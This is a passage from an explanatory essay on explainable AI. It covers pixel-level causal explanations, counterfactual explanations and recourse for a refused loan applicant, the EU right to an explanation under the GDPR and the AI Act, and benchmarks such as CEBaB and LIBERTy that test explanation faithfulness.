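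ReX also does worse than several gradient methods on deletion, a common test that removes the top-ranked pixels and gives a better score when confidence drops faster. Chockler and colleagues reject this test for images with several sufficient sets of pixels. One starfish photograph had four such sets, and confidence stays high until all of them are gone. Their objection is sound because deletion is a "but for" test. As in the example with two starfish, removing one sufficient set doesn't change the label while another remains.

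The number of times ReX runs the network grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels. On a single graphics processor, ReX took about 6 seconds per image, including the final step. Grad-CAM produces its map almost instantly, but finding a sufficient set from the map brought the total to about 4 seconds.

### What replaces the masked pixels

Every ReX explanation depends on the masking value. If a network labels dark images "night sky" and ReX masks with black, the explanation is the empty set, because the fully masked image also gets that label. A white mask would give a different explanation. Integrated gradients similarly depends on its baseline. With a black baseline, the pixels of a black beetle get a score of zero, however the network uses them.

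Masked images are also unusual inputs for a classifier. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to compare networks, reports that virtually every image ReX generates lies outside the distribution of the training data. LIME and SHAP had the same weakness on the COMPAS records, and a company could presumably train a detector for masked photographs too. Requiring the chosen pixels to produce the label whatever the other pixels are would remove the dependence on one masking value, but Chockler and colleagues report that the resulting explanations are much less intuitive.

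The randomization test can also check methods that look for sufficient pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which finds such pixels with gradually adjustable masks, ran the test on 100 ImageNet photographs. The regions selected for the trained network and for a random one overlapped in only 4% of their combined area.

### Making actual causes computable

Masking one pixel does not alter another, so ReX can always leave W empty. In a process with several stages, such as Alice's application, an exact method may have to try every possible W, and the number of possibilities doubles with each added variable. Probabilistic causal impact, a method from Urbaniak and colleagues, instead samples many choices of W at random. For each choice, it estimates whether the outcome would have stayed the same with the candidate cause unchanged, and whether it would have changed with the candidate altered.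 It averages these estimates into a graded score. Without W, the method wrongly ranks Alice's credit above her gender, and including W corrects the ranking.

On a synthetic model, the scores matched the exact theory in all ten checks, and the method still worked at sizes where exact enumeration could not finish within an hour. Sampling can miss a cause that only a rare choice of W reveals, and in the worst case finding it takes as much computation as enumeration. The method also needs a fitted causal model of the whole process. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that different models can fit the same data equally well, as the two graphs of income and balance did.

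## A refused loan: counterfactual explanations, recourse and the right to an explanation

Someone refused a loan usually wants to know what change would have produced a different decision, whereas ReX looks for pixels that are enough to keep a label. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that companies should report such a change for every automated decision about a person, favourable or not. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. They wanted these counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

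### Finding the smallest change

Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Given a person's data x, a model f and a desired output y′, they look for the altered data x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the person's real data. In practice a program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. It repeats this search from several random starting points, because a single run can get stuck on a poor answer.

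The distance d is a choice. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, or how far a typical person's value lies from the median. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies widely between people. Summing absolute differences, and not squares, tends to leave most features as they were, so the result fits into a sentence.

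The refused applicant has an income of 75 and a balance of 25, in thousands of dollars, which give her a score of 200. She needs 225. Raising either her income to 100 or her balance to 30 would be enough. If each change is measured relative to how much that figure varies, the balance change is smaller unless balances vary less than a fifth as much as incomes. If the changes are instead measured by squared differences in dollars, the smallest change that reaches 225 adds about $960 to her income and $4,810 to her balance, which is harder to explain.

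All three statements are true causal claims about the bank's model, and anyone with access to it can confirm them by submitting the altered figures.

### From a true statement to good advice

The applicant can't alter her income and leave everything else alone, because people in her position save 30% of their salary. Karimi and colleagues therefore treat each thing she could do as an intervention in the world and calculate the consequences with her structural causal model:

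1. **Infer the outside factors.** These contribute 2.5 to her balance, the part that her salary does not explain.
2. **Intervene.** Set her income to 85 and keep the savings equation.
3. **Predict.** Her balance becomes 0.3 × 85 + 2.5 = 28, and her score becomes 85 + 5 × 28 = 225.

A pay rise of $10,000 is enough, because each extra thousand adds 1 point directly and 1.5 points through her savings. The counterfactual explanation gave a figure of $25,000, which assumes that she saves none of the rise. The bank's model would approve someone in that position, but if the applicant's income reached $100,000, her balance would also rise to $32,500 and her score to 262.5, far above what she needs. The explanation is correct about the model, but following it would lead her to seek a rise $15,000 larger than necessary.

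Sometimes such advice doesn't work at all, because changing one feature also changes another. Karimi and colleagues imagine rice farmers who learn from a model that a higher field would give them a better harvest. Moving 100 metres uphill also lowers the temperature by about 1°C, which may cancel the benefit. They proved that changing only the features in a counterfactual explanation is, in general, guaranteed to produce the promised result only if those features don't affect any others. The advice to reach a balance of 30 meets this condition, since her savings don't affect her salary.

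They also proved that the easiest intervention is never harder than following the counterfactual explanation. This is almost true by definition, because their search includes the actions that the explanation would suggest. How much easier it is depends on how one measures difficulty. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range in the data, and by this measure adding $5,000 to the balance is about twice as hard as adding $10,000 to the salary. Many applicants would find saving $5,000 easier. The causal model predicts what an action will achieve, but somebody has to specify its difficulty separately.

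The three-step calculation also assumes that an action either replaces a variable's usual causes or leaves the variable to be determined by them alone. Money from family does neither, because it adds to the applicant's balance while she can go on saving as before. Karimi and colleagues therefore add the gift to the result of the savings equation. A pay rise of $5,000 and a gift of $2,500 would bring her balance to 25 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 29 and her score to 80 + 145 = 225.

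Using records of German borrowers, Karimi and colleagues compared counterfactual explanations with interventions chosen using a causal model for 50 people whom a classifier had labelled bad risks. Following the counterfactual explanations took on average 39% more effort than the easiest intervention when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. One 32-year-old man wanted $1,938 over 24 months. His counterfactual explanation changed only his age, to 38, so he would have had to wait six years. The alternative was to apply the following year for $800 less, which, according to the causal model, would also shorten the loan to 22 months. But Karimi and colleagues had estimated the causal equations from the same kind of records by linear regression, and nobody checked whether the advice would have worked for a real borrower.

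Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the algorithms that can generate counterfactual explanations for any model. They concluded that these algorithms have no basis in causal theory and produce spurious correlations instead of causes and effects. Their conclusion is a fair warning to applicants who might act on the explanations, but it goes too far as a description of the model, because the algorithms do test changes to its inputs.

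Wachter and colleagues admit that they treat the features as independent, and they defend this choice. A counterfactual explanation can help find mistakes in the data. If the bank recorded a balance of $25,000 when the applicant had $35,000, correcting the entry would not change her salary, so no savings equation applies. Changing one figure and holding the rest fixed is the right calculation for someone contesting a decision on these grounds. Wachter and colleagues add that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain to the public, a point that the next difficulty supports.

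### When nobody knows the savings equation

The smallest sufficient action brings the applicant exactly to the threshold, so a small error in the savings equation can make it fail. If she saved only 20% of her pay rise, an income of 85 would give her a balance of 27 and a score of 220, and the bank would refuse her again.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true structural equations, however much data of any kind they have. The exception is again an action on features that affect no others. Their proof uses two causal models that give the same results for every observation and experiment but different counterfactuals for individuals. Something similar could happen with savings. In one world, people who save more than others at a low salary also save more at a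 high one. In another, people who save more than others at a low salary save less at a high one, and those who save less at a low salary save more. If deviations from the average are equally common in both directions, the two worlds produce the same records. Even an experiment that assigned salaries at random would not distinguish them, because it would show each person at only one salary. But the advice for a particular applicant could differ between the two worlds.

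Karimi and colleagues offer two ways to give good advice when success can't be guaranteed. The first uses a statistical method called a Gaussian process to average over many possible equations. It recommends an action only if the expected chance of approval, minus a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty, is above one half. The second estimates an action's average effect on people who match the applicant on every feature the action leaves unaffected, without assuming any particular form for the equations.

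They tested both on a simulated loan problem with seven variables, including education, income and savings. Because they had written the equations, they could check whether each piece of advice would work. The table gives the percentage of people for whom the advice worked under each of three kinds of lending model, and the average effort the advice required under the first kind.

| Source of the advice | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Cost (logistic regression) |
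|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15.8 |
| Fitted linear equations | 19 | 80 | 94 | 15.4 |
| Fitted curved equations | 41 | 87 | 92 | 15.6 |
| Gaussian process | 100 | 100 | 100 | 18.0 |
| Average over similar people | 94 | 95 | 100 | 23.7 |

With logistic regression, advice from the fitted linear equations failed four times out of five, although it required almost the same effort as advice from the true equations. Much of the improvement probably comes from the safety margin. Advice based on the average over similar people requires more effort because the action has to suit a whole group.

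The better method for the applicant depends on the source of the 2.5 that her income does not explain. If she is frugal by nature, it will still be there when she reapplies, so a calculation specific to her makes sense. If it came from a single lucky year, the average for people like her is the better guide. Both methods require someone to supply the causal graph and rule out hidden common causes.

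### Several true answers to one question

Any income and balance for which income + 5 × balance equals 225 would have reversed the refusal. The bank could tell the applicant, for example, that she needed an income of 80 and a balance of 29. Wachter and colleagues do not think the nearest counterfactual is always the most useful. They suggest giving people several varied counterfactuals and taking into account which circumstances each person can change. DiCE, a later tool, searches for a varied set in a single calculation.

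The choice of distance measure can change the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distances and race restricted to its two recorded values, one answer included an earlier grade average of 8.4 and another an average of −1.6, both impossible. With a distance based on the median absolute deviation, the earlier grades stayed the same and the exam scores changed by plausible amounts.

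For both black students among the five, the counterfactual explanation also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. For the three white students, race stayed the same, so anyone who saw only their explanations could have thought it irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual explanation which leaves a feature out does not show that the model ignores it. A company that wanted to hide something about its model could presumably choose to publish the least embarrassing of the true explanations.

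### A phone contract for €10 a month

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that European law contained no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, mentions such an explanation only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble. But Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what those words require in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

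A mobile phone operator in Austria refused CK a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that this was a trade secret. In 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It disclosed nothing further, and when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city decided that the company had already done enough.

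CK went to court again. The judges in Vienna noticed that the information she had received showed her credit as very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. An expert they appointed recommended that the company disclose her data, its mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended that the company list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The judges asked the Court of Justice how much of this EU law required.

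The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. She needs this mainly to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. If the profile that CK received differed from the one that led to her being refused the contract, the company must also explain the difference.

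In paragraph 62, the Court said that the judges in Vienna "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This leaves the decision to the national court and creates no duty to provide counterfactual explanations, but it makes them a promising way for a lender to comply. "With a balance of $30,000, you would have got the loan" is the kind of information the Court had in mind, provided that the applicant also learns which of her data the bank used.

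If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court of Justice found that an Austrian rule that normally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) summarises it as requiring organisations that use certain high-risk systems in their decisions to give the people affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, which include credit scoring. The article applies when a system supports a decision, so the bank could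 owe the applicant an explanation even if a loan officer made the final decision.

It is not certain when the applicant can rely on Article 86. The original text of Article 113, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and its exceptions did not mention Article 86. In 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, specifies that the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

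Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But the provisions that determine which systems count as high-risk are in Chapter III, among the postponed sections. A bank could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027. Until a court or an amendment resolves this, an applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR, provided the decision was fully automated.

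### Scoring the methods against the law

Sovrano and colleagues rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and compared the ratings with what they took the AI Act to require. For Article 86, they counted faithfulness, robustness and brevity. Faithfulness means that the explanation names all the features that influenced the output and no others. Robustness means that the explanation stays stable under small changes and, with half the weight, that it resists manipulation. A method's overall score is the average of the three.

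SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which finds short if-then rules, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to select rules, scored 0.67. DiCE scores 0.67 and LIME 0.40 under the same formula. DiCE loses most of its points on stability, scoring 1 out of 5 because its answers change from run to run.

The totals depend on the ratings, which Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft before revising every one from the literature. They warn that a high total does not prove compliance. They varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, which left the rankings within each group of properties unchanged, but they did not vary the ratings in the same way. SHAP's lead depends on its 5 out of 5 for faithfulness. With a 3, its total would fall to 0.67, level with DiCE. SHAP also received 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, which seems too high given how often it gave misleading explanations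 of the disguised COMPAS classifier.

The ranking also fits poorly with the Court's suggestion in paragraph 62, though that suggestion concerned a different law. DiCE reports which changes would have reversed a decision. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for flexible models, SHAP's scores may be no better than random guessing at predicting the effect of a change to the inputs. An applicant may get different answers from two runs of DiCE, but if both are correct about the model, either could help her contest the refusal.

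### Whether the law asks for causes or mechanisms

None of these rules requires a causal model of the applicant's life or an account of what the parts of a neural network compute. The Court wrote that people have a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved" in the decision, but it meant the procedure for turning personal data into a result, and it rejected a full description of the steps as unsuitable for the person affected. The AI Act goes further by requiring companies that build high-risk systems to document each system's design, logic and parameters. But that documentation covers the system as a whole, and a company can list every parameter of a network without knowing what any of them contributes to a refusal.

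The Court's phrase "actually applied" is the closest the law comes to a causal standard. An explanation that names the wrong feature doesn't describe the procedure the company applied, however convincing it sounds. One way to meet this standard is to show how different data would have changed the result, which requires only intervening on the model's inputs. Sovrano and colleagues did not include causal grounding among their seven properties, and they note that legal explanations may go beyond purely causal accounts.

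The law supports recourse less than it supports contesting a decision. The bank may truthfully tell the applicant that an income of $100,000 would have been enough, and the judgment does not oblige it to work out that $85,000 would probably have been enough too.

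## Restaurant reviews and CVs: testing explanations against known effects

Sovrano and colleagues judged SHAP's faithfulness from the literature. Measuring faithfulness requires a reference to compare the explanation with, and for most models nobody knows the correct explanation. Two benchmarks for language models provide a reference by changing a single fact behind a text and recording how the model's output changes.

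### What makes an explanation good

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to understand a defendant's risk score.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness, because people who need the explanation do not already know how the model works. Measuring how well people do their jobs with it does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model at the right moments and perform better, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model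 works.

Researchers have therefore devised tests that need no human opinion. Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests rest on three assumptions:

- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method fails if it explains two such models differently.
- A model reasons similarly about similar inputs, so explanations should be stable under small changes.
- Each part of the input contributes independently. A tester can then delete the top-ranked words to see whether the output changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words to see whether it stays the same (sufficiency).

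All three assumptions can be false. Two programs can reach the same answers by different steps, which matters for a mechanistic explanation but not for an output-based one. A model may treat two similar cases very differently, and faithful explanations of them would then differ too. The photograph with two starfish violates the third assumption, because removing either starfish leaves the label unchanged.

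Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to test models that are supposedly readable by design. Attention weights show how strongly a network draws on each word, and many people treated them as explanations until later studies cast doubt on this. The pneumonia model passes easily because its 56 graphs and baseline are the whole calculation. Most other explanations are approximations and will be unfaithful in some cases, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

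Faithfulness is only one of the qualities people want. Meike Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, list twelve:

- **Content:** correctness (their word for faithfulness), completeness, consistency, continuity (stability under small changes), contrastivity and covariate complexity (whether the features in the explanation are easy to understand).
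- **Presentation:** compactness, composition and confidence.
- **The user:** context, coherence with what the user already knows, and controllability.

The qualities people want in an explanation can conflict. A complete explanation of a large network is not compact, and an explanation that exposes an unexpected fault will not fit what the user believed.

In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sort tests of explanations by who takes part. In the most demanding tests, experts use the explanations in their real work, as when doctors make diagnoses. In the next, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output. The least demanding tests involve no people and measure a formal property, which is informative only if the property is known to be connected to what people need.

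Chou and colleagues report that Andreas Holzinger defines causability as the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert a specified level of causal understanding, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, in a particular context of use. Satisfaction is easy to measure with a questionnaire, but checking the expert's causal understanding requires knowing the real causes.

Most of these criteria face the same obstacle. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can directly observe a model's decision process, so researchers measure faithfulness through substitutes that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models. The randomization test for heatmaps is one such substitute, and it cannot show which heatmap is correct.

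### Changing one thing about a meal

The effect of a single change is easier to establish than a complete explanation. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark of restaurant reviews, which language models read to predict a rating of one to five stars. The benchmark tests concept-based explanations. For example, an explanation that gives a score to "good service" implies how the prediction would change if the service had been different, and the benchmark checks whether that is correct.

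The quantity it uses is the causal concept effect. If f is the model, X a text, and C a concept that changes from c to c′, the effect is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)].

For a single text x, the individual effect is f(x′) − f(x), where x′ is the text the same person would have written if only the concept had been different. The model returns a probability for each label, so the effect is a list of changes, one per label. The intervention takes place in the world, at the restaurant, and the effect is the resulting change in the model's output.

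We can't observe how a diner would have reviewed the same meal with a politer waiter, so Abraham and colleagues paid people to rewrite 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each rewrite changed whether the food, service, ambiance or noise was good, bad or not mentioned, and was meant to keep everything else the same. In one simplified example, the original review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. In the rewritten version the waiter is friendly, and the rating rises from four stars to five. The collection has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each one, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the rewritten aspect had the intended value.

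Changing the food in a review from bad to good raised readers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and raised the predictions of BERT, a widely used language model, by 1.90. The same change to service raised readers' ratings by 0.98 and BERT's predictions by 1.42. Service therefore affects BERT's predictions more than it affects readers' ratings, and a faithful explanation of BERT should report the larger effect, 1.42.

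### How the methods fared on reviews

Abraham and colleagues compared several ways of estimating these effects without access to the rewritten reviews. Four of them work with the model's internal states or retrain it:

- TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate texts with and without the concept, using the network's internal states. This gives a direction in the space of those states, and TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a small step in that direction.
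- ConceptSHAP divides credit among such concept directions with Shapley values.
- INLP erases a concept. It repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and removes the direction that the classifier uses, and the change in the prediction is its estimate of the effect.
- CausaLM trains a new version of the model whose internal states lack the concept but keep a likely confounder.

Another method, S-Learner, fits a simple model that predicts BERT's output from the concept labels, then switches one label. The baseline for all these methods was matching. To estimate how good service would have changed a review's score, matching picks another real review with the same food, ambiance and noise labels but good service, and takes the difference between BERT's two predictions.

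This baseline did best overall. INLP tied with it on one of three measures of error, the one based only on the direction of an effect. Access to a network's internals did not make up for the lack of a good comparison.

The comparison somewhat favored matching, though, because it used the type of change the editor had made and predicted labels for every aspect of the review. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM used neither. TCAV gives the same estimate whether the editor changed the description of the food from good to bad or deleted it from the review, so it cannot be right about both unless the two effects are equal. The result shows that TCAV estimates these particular effects poorly, but not that the concept directions it finds are meaningless.

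In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) then had ChatGPT do the rewriting. They told it which concept to change and which others to hold fixed, and ran the model under study on both versions. Averaged over five models and three measures, the error was between 0.30 and 0.32, where zero is perfect. The original matching baseline had an error of 0.58. A new matching method, trained partly on ChatGPT's rewrites, reduced this to 0.52 and ran up to 1,000 times faster than generating text. When Gat and colleagues added the human rewrites to the pool of reviews the new method could choose from, its error fell to 0.09. Matching can evidently work very well when the pool contains a good match, but normally the pool contains only reviews that other people wrote about other meals.

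Gat and colleagues also proposed a minimum standard called order-faithfulness: if an explanation ranks one change above another, the first change must have the larger effect. An employer who wants to know whether gender affects a hiring model's decisions more than experience does needs the order to be right, even if the exact numbers are off. Gat and colleagues proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard, and that a hidden confounder can make any method based only on observed data fail it. But the first proof requires the approximate counterfactuals to give the right prediction on average, and experiments are needed to test whether a language model's rewrites do so.

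### Texts with known causes

The human rewrites in CEBaB are themselves guesses about what a diner would have written. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the guesses with calculation. They wrote down a structural causal model for each of three tasks and had GPT-4o turn its variables into text:

- **Disease reports.** A patient describes symptoms in a forum post, and the model under study predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The disease causes the symptoms.
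- **CVs.** A job applicant writes a personal statement, and the model predicts how good a candidate the applicant is. Gender, race and age affect education, which affects work experience, volunteering and the final judgement.
- **Nurse interviews.** A nurse talks to someone from human resources, and the model predicts whether the nurse has experienced no violence at work, verbal violence or physical violence. The causal graph comes from a study of nurses in Minnesota.

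The texts average more than 300 words. The test sets contain 932 pairs of disease reports, 998 pairs of CVs and 1,317 pairs of interviews. Each pair consists of an original text and its counterfactual.

One published pair of interviews shows how the calculation works. The original nurse is an African American man in a psychiatric department. The causal model codes men as 1, women as 0 and African Americans as 0, and assigns a department by rounding

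0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise.

Department 1 is intensive care and department 2 is psychiatry. Suppose the noise for this nurse was 0.7. The sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.6, which rounds to 2. To change the nurse's gender, the program keeps the noise, sets gender to 0 and recalculates. The new sum is 1.1, which rounds to 1, so the counterfactual nurse is a woman in intensive care. The program then recalculates any other variable that depends on gender and asks GPT-4o for a new interview.

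This is the three-step procedure for a structural counterfactual. Two of the outside factors concern only the writing. A persona supplies personal details, such as learning Spanish at 40, and a template supplies the order of topics. Both stay the same in the new text. GPT-4o also runs at a setting that removes randomness, so that the two interviews don't differ by chance. Under these conditions, the exact effect on the model is the difference between the model's outputs for the two texts.

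### Eight methods on five models

Toker and colleagues explained three models they had trained on the generated texts (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) and two they used without further training (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o). They tested eight explanation methods. Five use matching and differ in what they count as similar. One uses a language model, Gemini, to rewrite the text. LEACE, a more recent way of erasing a concept, removes all the information about it that a linear classifier could use. ConceptSHAP ranks concepts across a whole data set, so Toker and colleagues tested it only on that task.

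The table gives results for individual texts. Order-faithfulness here is the share of labels, from 0 to 1, for which the explanation correctly identifies which of two changes to the same text raises the label's probability more.

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on the predicted probabilities of concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
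| Matching on the predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, encoder for sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, general-purpose encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (LEACE), disease reports only | 0.65 | 0.46 |

An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, and the matching method looks for the texts with the most similar lists. The best method used an encoder trained to predict the same label as the models under study. LEACE's score covers only one data set and the three trained models, so it isn't comparable with the others. On the same data and models, rewriting scored about 0.59 and 0.47, so LEACE was only slightly worse. If there are no ties, random guessing would get about half of the comparisons right, so neither method was better than guessing at ordering effects.

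The winning method's lead depends heavily on which model it explains. Its encoder is a version of DeBERTa trained on the task, and its error was only 0.16 when the model being explained was also a DeBERTa trained on the task. The error was 0.48 for GPT-4o and averaged 0.41 for Llama-3.1, almost the same as the general-purpose encoder's 0.42. Part of the method's success therefore seems to come from the similarity between its encoder and the model it explains, which doesn't help someone who wants to explain a large commercial system.

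The same idea had also failed on restaurant reviews, where Gat and colleagues matched texts using an encoder trained to predict star ratings. Its error of 0.66 was the same as for matching reviews at random. Toker and colleagues suggest that an encoder trained on the task learns which differences between texts matter. That is plausible for their own data, but it does not explain the result on reviews. A lender or employer choosing a method could not assume that the best one on a benchmark would do well on its own documents.

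The results were similar when the methods ranked concepts across a whole data set. Matching with the trained encoder got between 78% and 88% of the order right, depending on the data set, and ConceptSHAP got between 33% and 45%. Even good rankings can miss an important concept. For GPT-4o on the CVs, work experience, education and race had the largest effects, but matching with the trained encoder put age in the top three instead of race, and rewriting put socioeconomic status in place of race.

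Even if an auditor did find race in the top three, the audited model might be responding only to education. In the causal model, race affects education, so some of the counterfactual applicants have different degrees as well as a different race. The measured effect is therefore a total effect, like the causal Shapley value for low income, which included its effect on savings.

### Why the rewrites stopped working

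Rewriting by a language model had by far the lowest error on CEBaB's restaurant reviews but one of the highest on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute this to the reference texts. For CEBaB, people edited short reviews by changing a few words, and a language model makes much the same edits when prompted, so its low error shows that it imitates human editors well. In LIBERTy, the reference text follows from equations that the language model isn't given. When it changes the male nurse to a woman, it has no information that she would have worked in a different department.

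They did not test this explanation, and the results on the disease reports cast doubt on whether it is complete. In the causal model for those reports, light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect headaches, but there are no other effects between symptoms. Removing a patient's dizziness should therefore change nothing else, so a simple edit is correct. Yet rewriting had its largest error on the disease reports, at 0.67, compared with 0.52 on CVs and 0.47 on interviews.

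Which model wrote the text may also matter. GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the texts available for matching, while Gemini did the rewriting. A model trained on GPT-4o's prose might react to signs that a different model wrote the text. Gemini also rewrote only one passage of each text, whereas GPT-4o wrote each counterfactual from scratch, often with different phrasing throughout. Having GPT-4o do the edits, or Gemini write the reference texts, would help separate these causes.

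The choice of prompt made some difference. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CVs and used the one that told Gemini which concepts to hold fixed and which might change as a consequence. They call it the best of the four, but in their results a prompt that only listed all the concepts had a slightly lower error (0.54 against 0.57), so giving Gemini more causal information did not reliably improve its rewrites. Rewriting had the lowest error of any method for GPT-4o on the CVs, which was an exception to the overall ranking.

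The two benchmarks define the right answer differently. An edited text is the right test for an auditor who wants to know what happens when someone edits a CV and submits it again. But to learn how the model would have treated a male applicant had he been a woman, the auditor needs to know what else in his life would have been different. As with the loan applicant's savings, the answer depends on a causal model that somebody has to supply.

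### What synthetic texts leave open

Toker and colleagues point out that their equations do not have to describe the world correctly. The benchmark measures effects on a model, and a model produces a definite output for any text, however the text was generated. This is right for the scoring, but the equations also determine which concepts occur together and which change together, and the rankings of the methods may depend on that.

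GPT-4o is also part of the causal model, so any change it makes to the text counts as part of the effect. In the published pair of interviews, the man says he first trained for a higher nursing licence and then found his calling in a lower one, while the woman says she started with the lower licence to get into nursing quickly. None of the equations specifies this difference, but a model that reacted to it would appear to be reacting to gender.

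Some concepts are missing from the generated texts. Thirteen people checked samples and could find or infer 94.2% of the concept values overall, but only 84.7% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive details, which are what an audit for discrimination depends on. The checkers rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility, although by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument this does not show whether a method for explaining the models is faithful.

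The benchmark can also measure how strongly the models react to each concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o reacts little to demographic details and suggest that its developers trained it not to. The evidence for this is mixed. On the CVs, GPT-4o reacted less strongly to gender and age than the equations imply, but its reaction to education was also only half as strong as they imply. It reacted more strongly to the nurses' race than the equations imply. GPT-4o was never given data from these equations, so there was no reason to expect its reactions to match them.

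### Whether explanations help people

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but not sufficient, because a correct explanation may still be too coarse to act on. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility. Just over three-quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful. The survey can't show whether the methods actually helped, and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part.

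In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to judge image classifiers for dog breeds. Some of the classifiers were defective, for example because they had learned to rely on the background of the photographs. The participants saw heatmaps along with the predicted labels, but they relied mainly on the labels to decide whether a classifier was sound. Labels are a poor way to find a hidden spurious correlation, because a classifier that relies on the background still gives correct labels as long as each breed appears against its usual background.

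A later paper by Adebayo and other colleagues, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), found that the methods themselves were part of the problem. The researchers trained models to rely on artificial clues, then tested whether heatmaps, concept directions and lists of influential training images would reveal those clues to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially for clues such as a blurred background, which a heatmap cannot easily highlight. The word "Posting", which LIME exposed in the newsgroup messages, was much easier to find.

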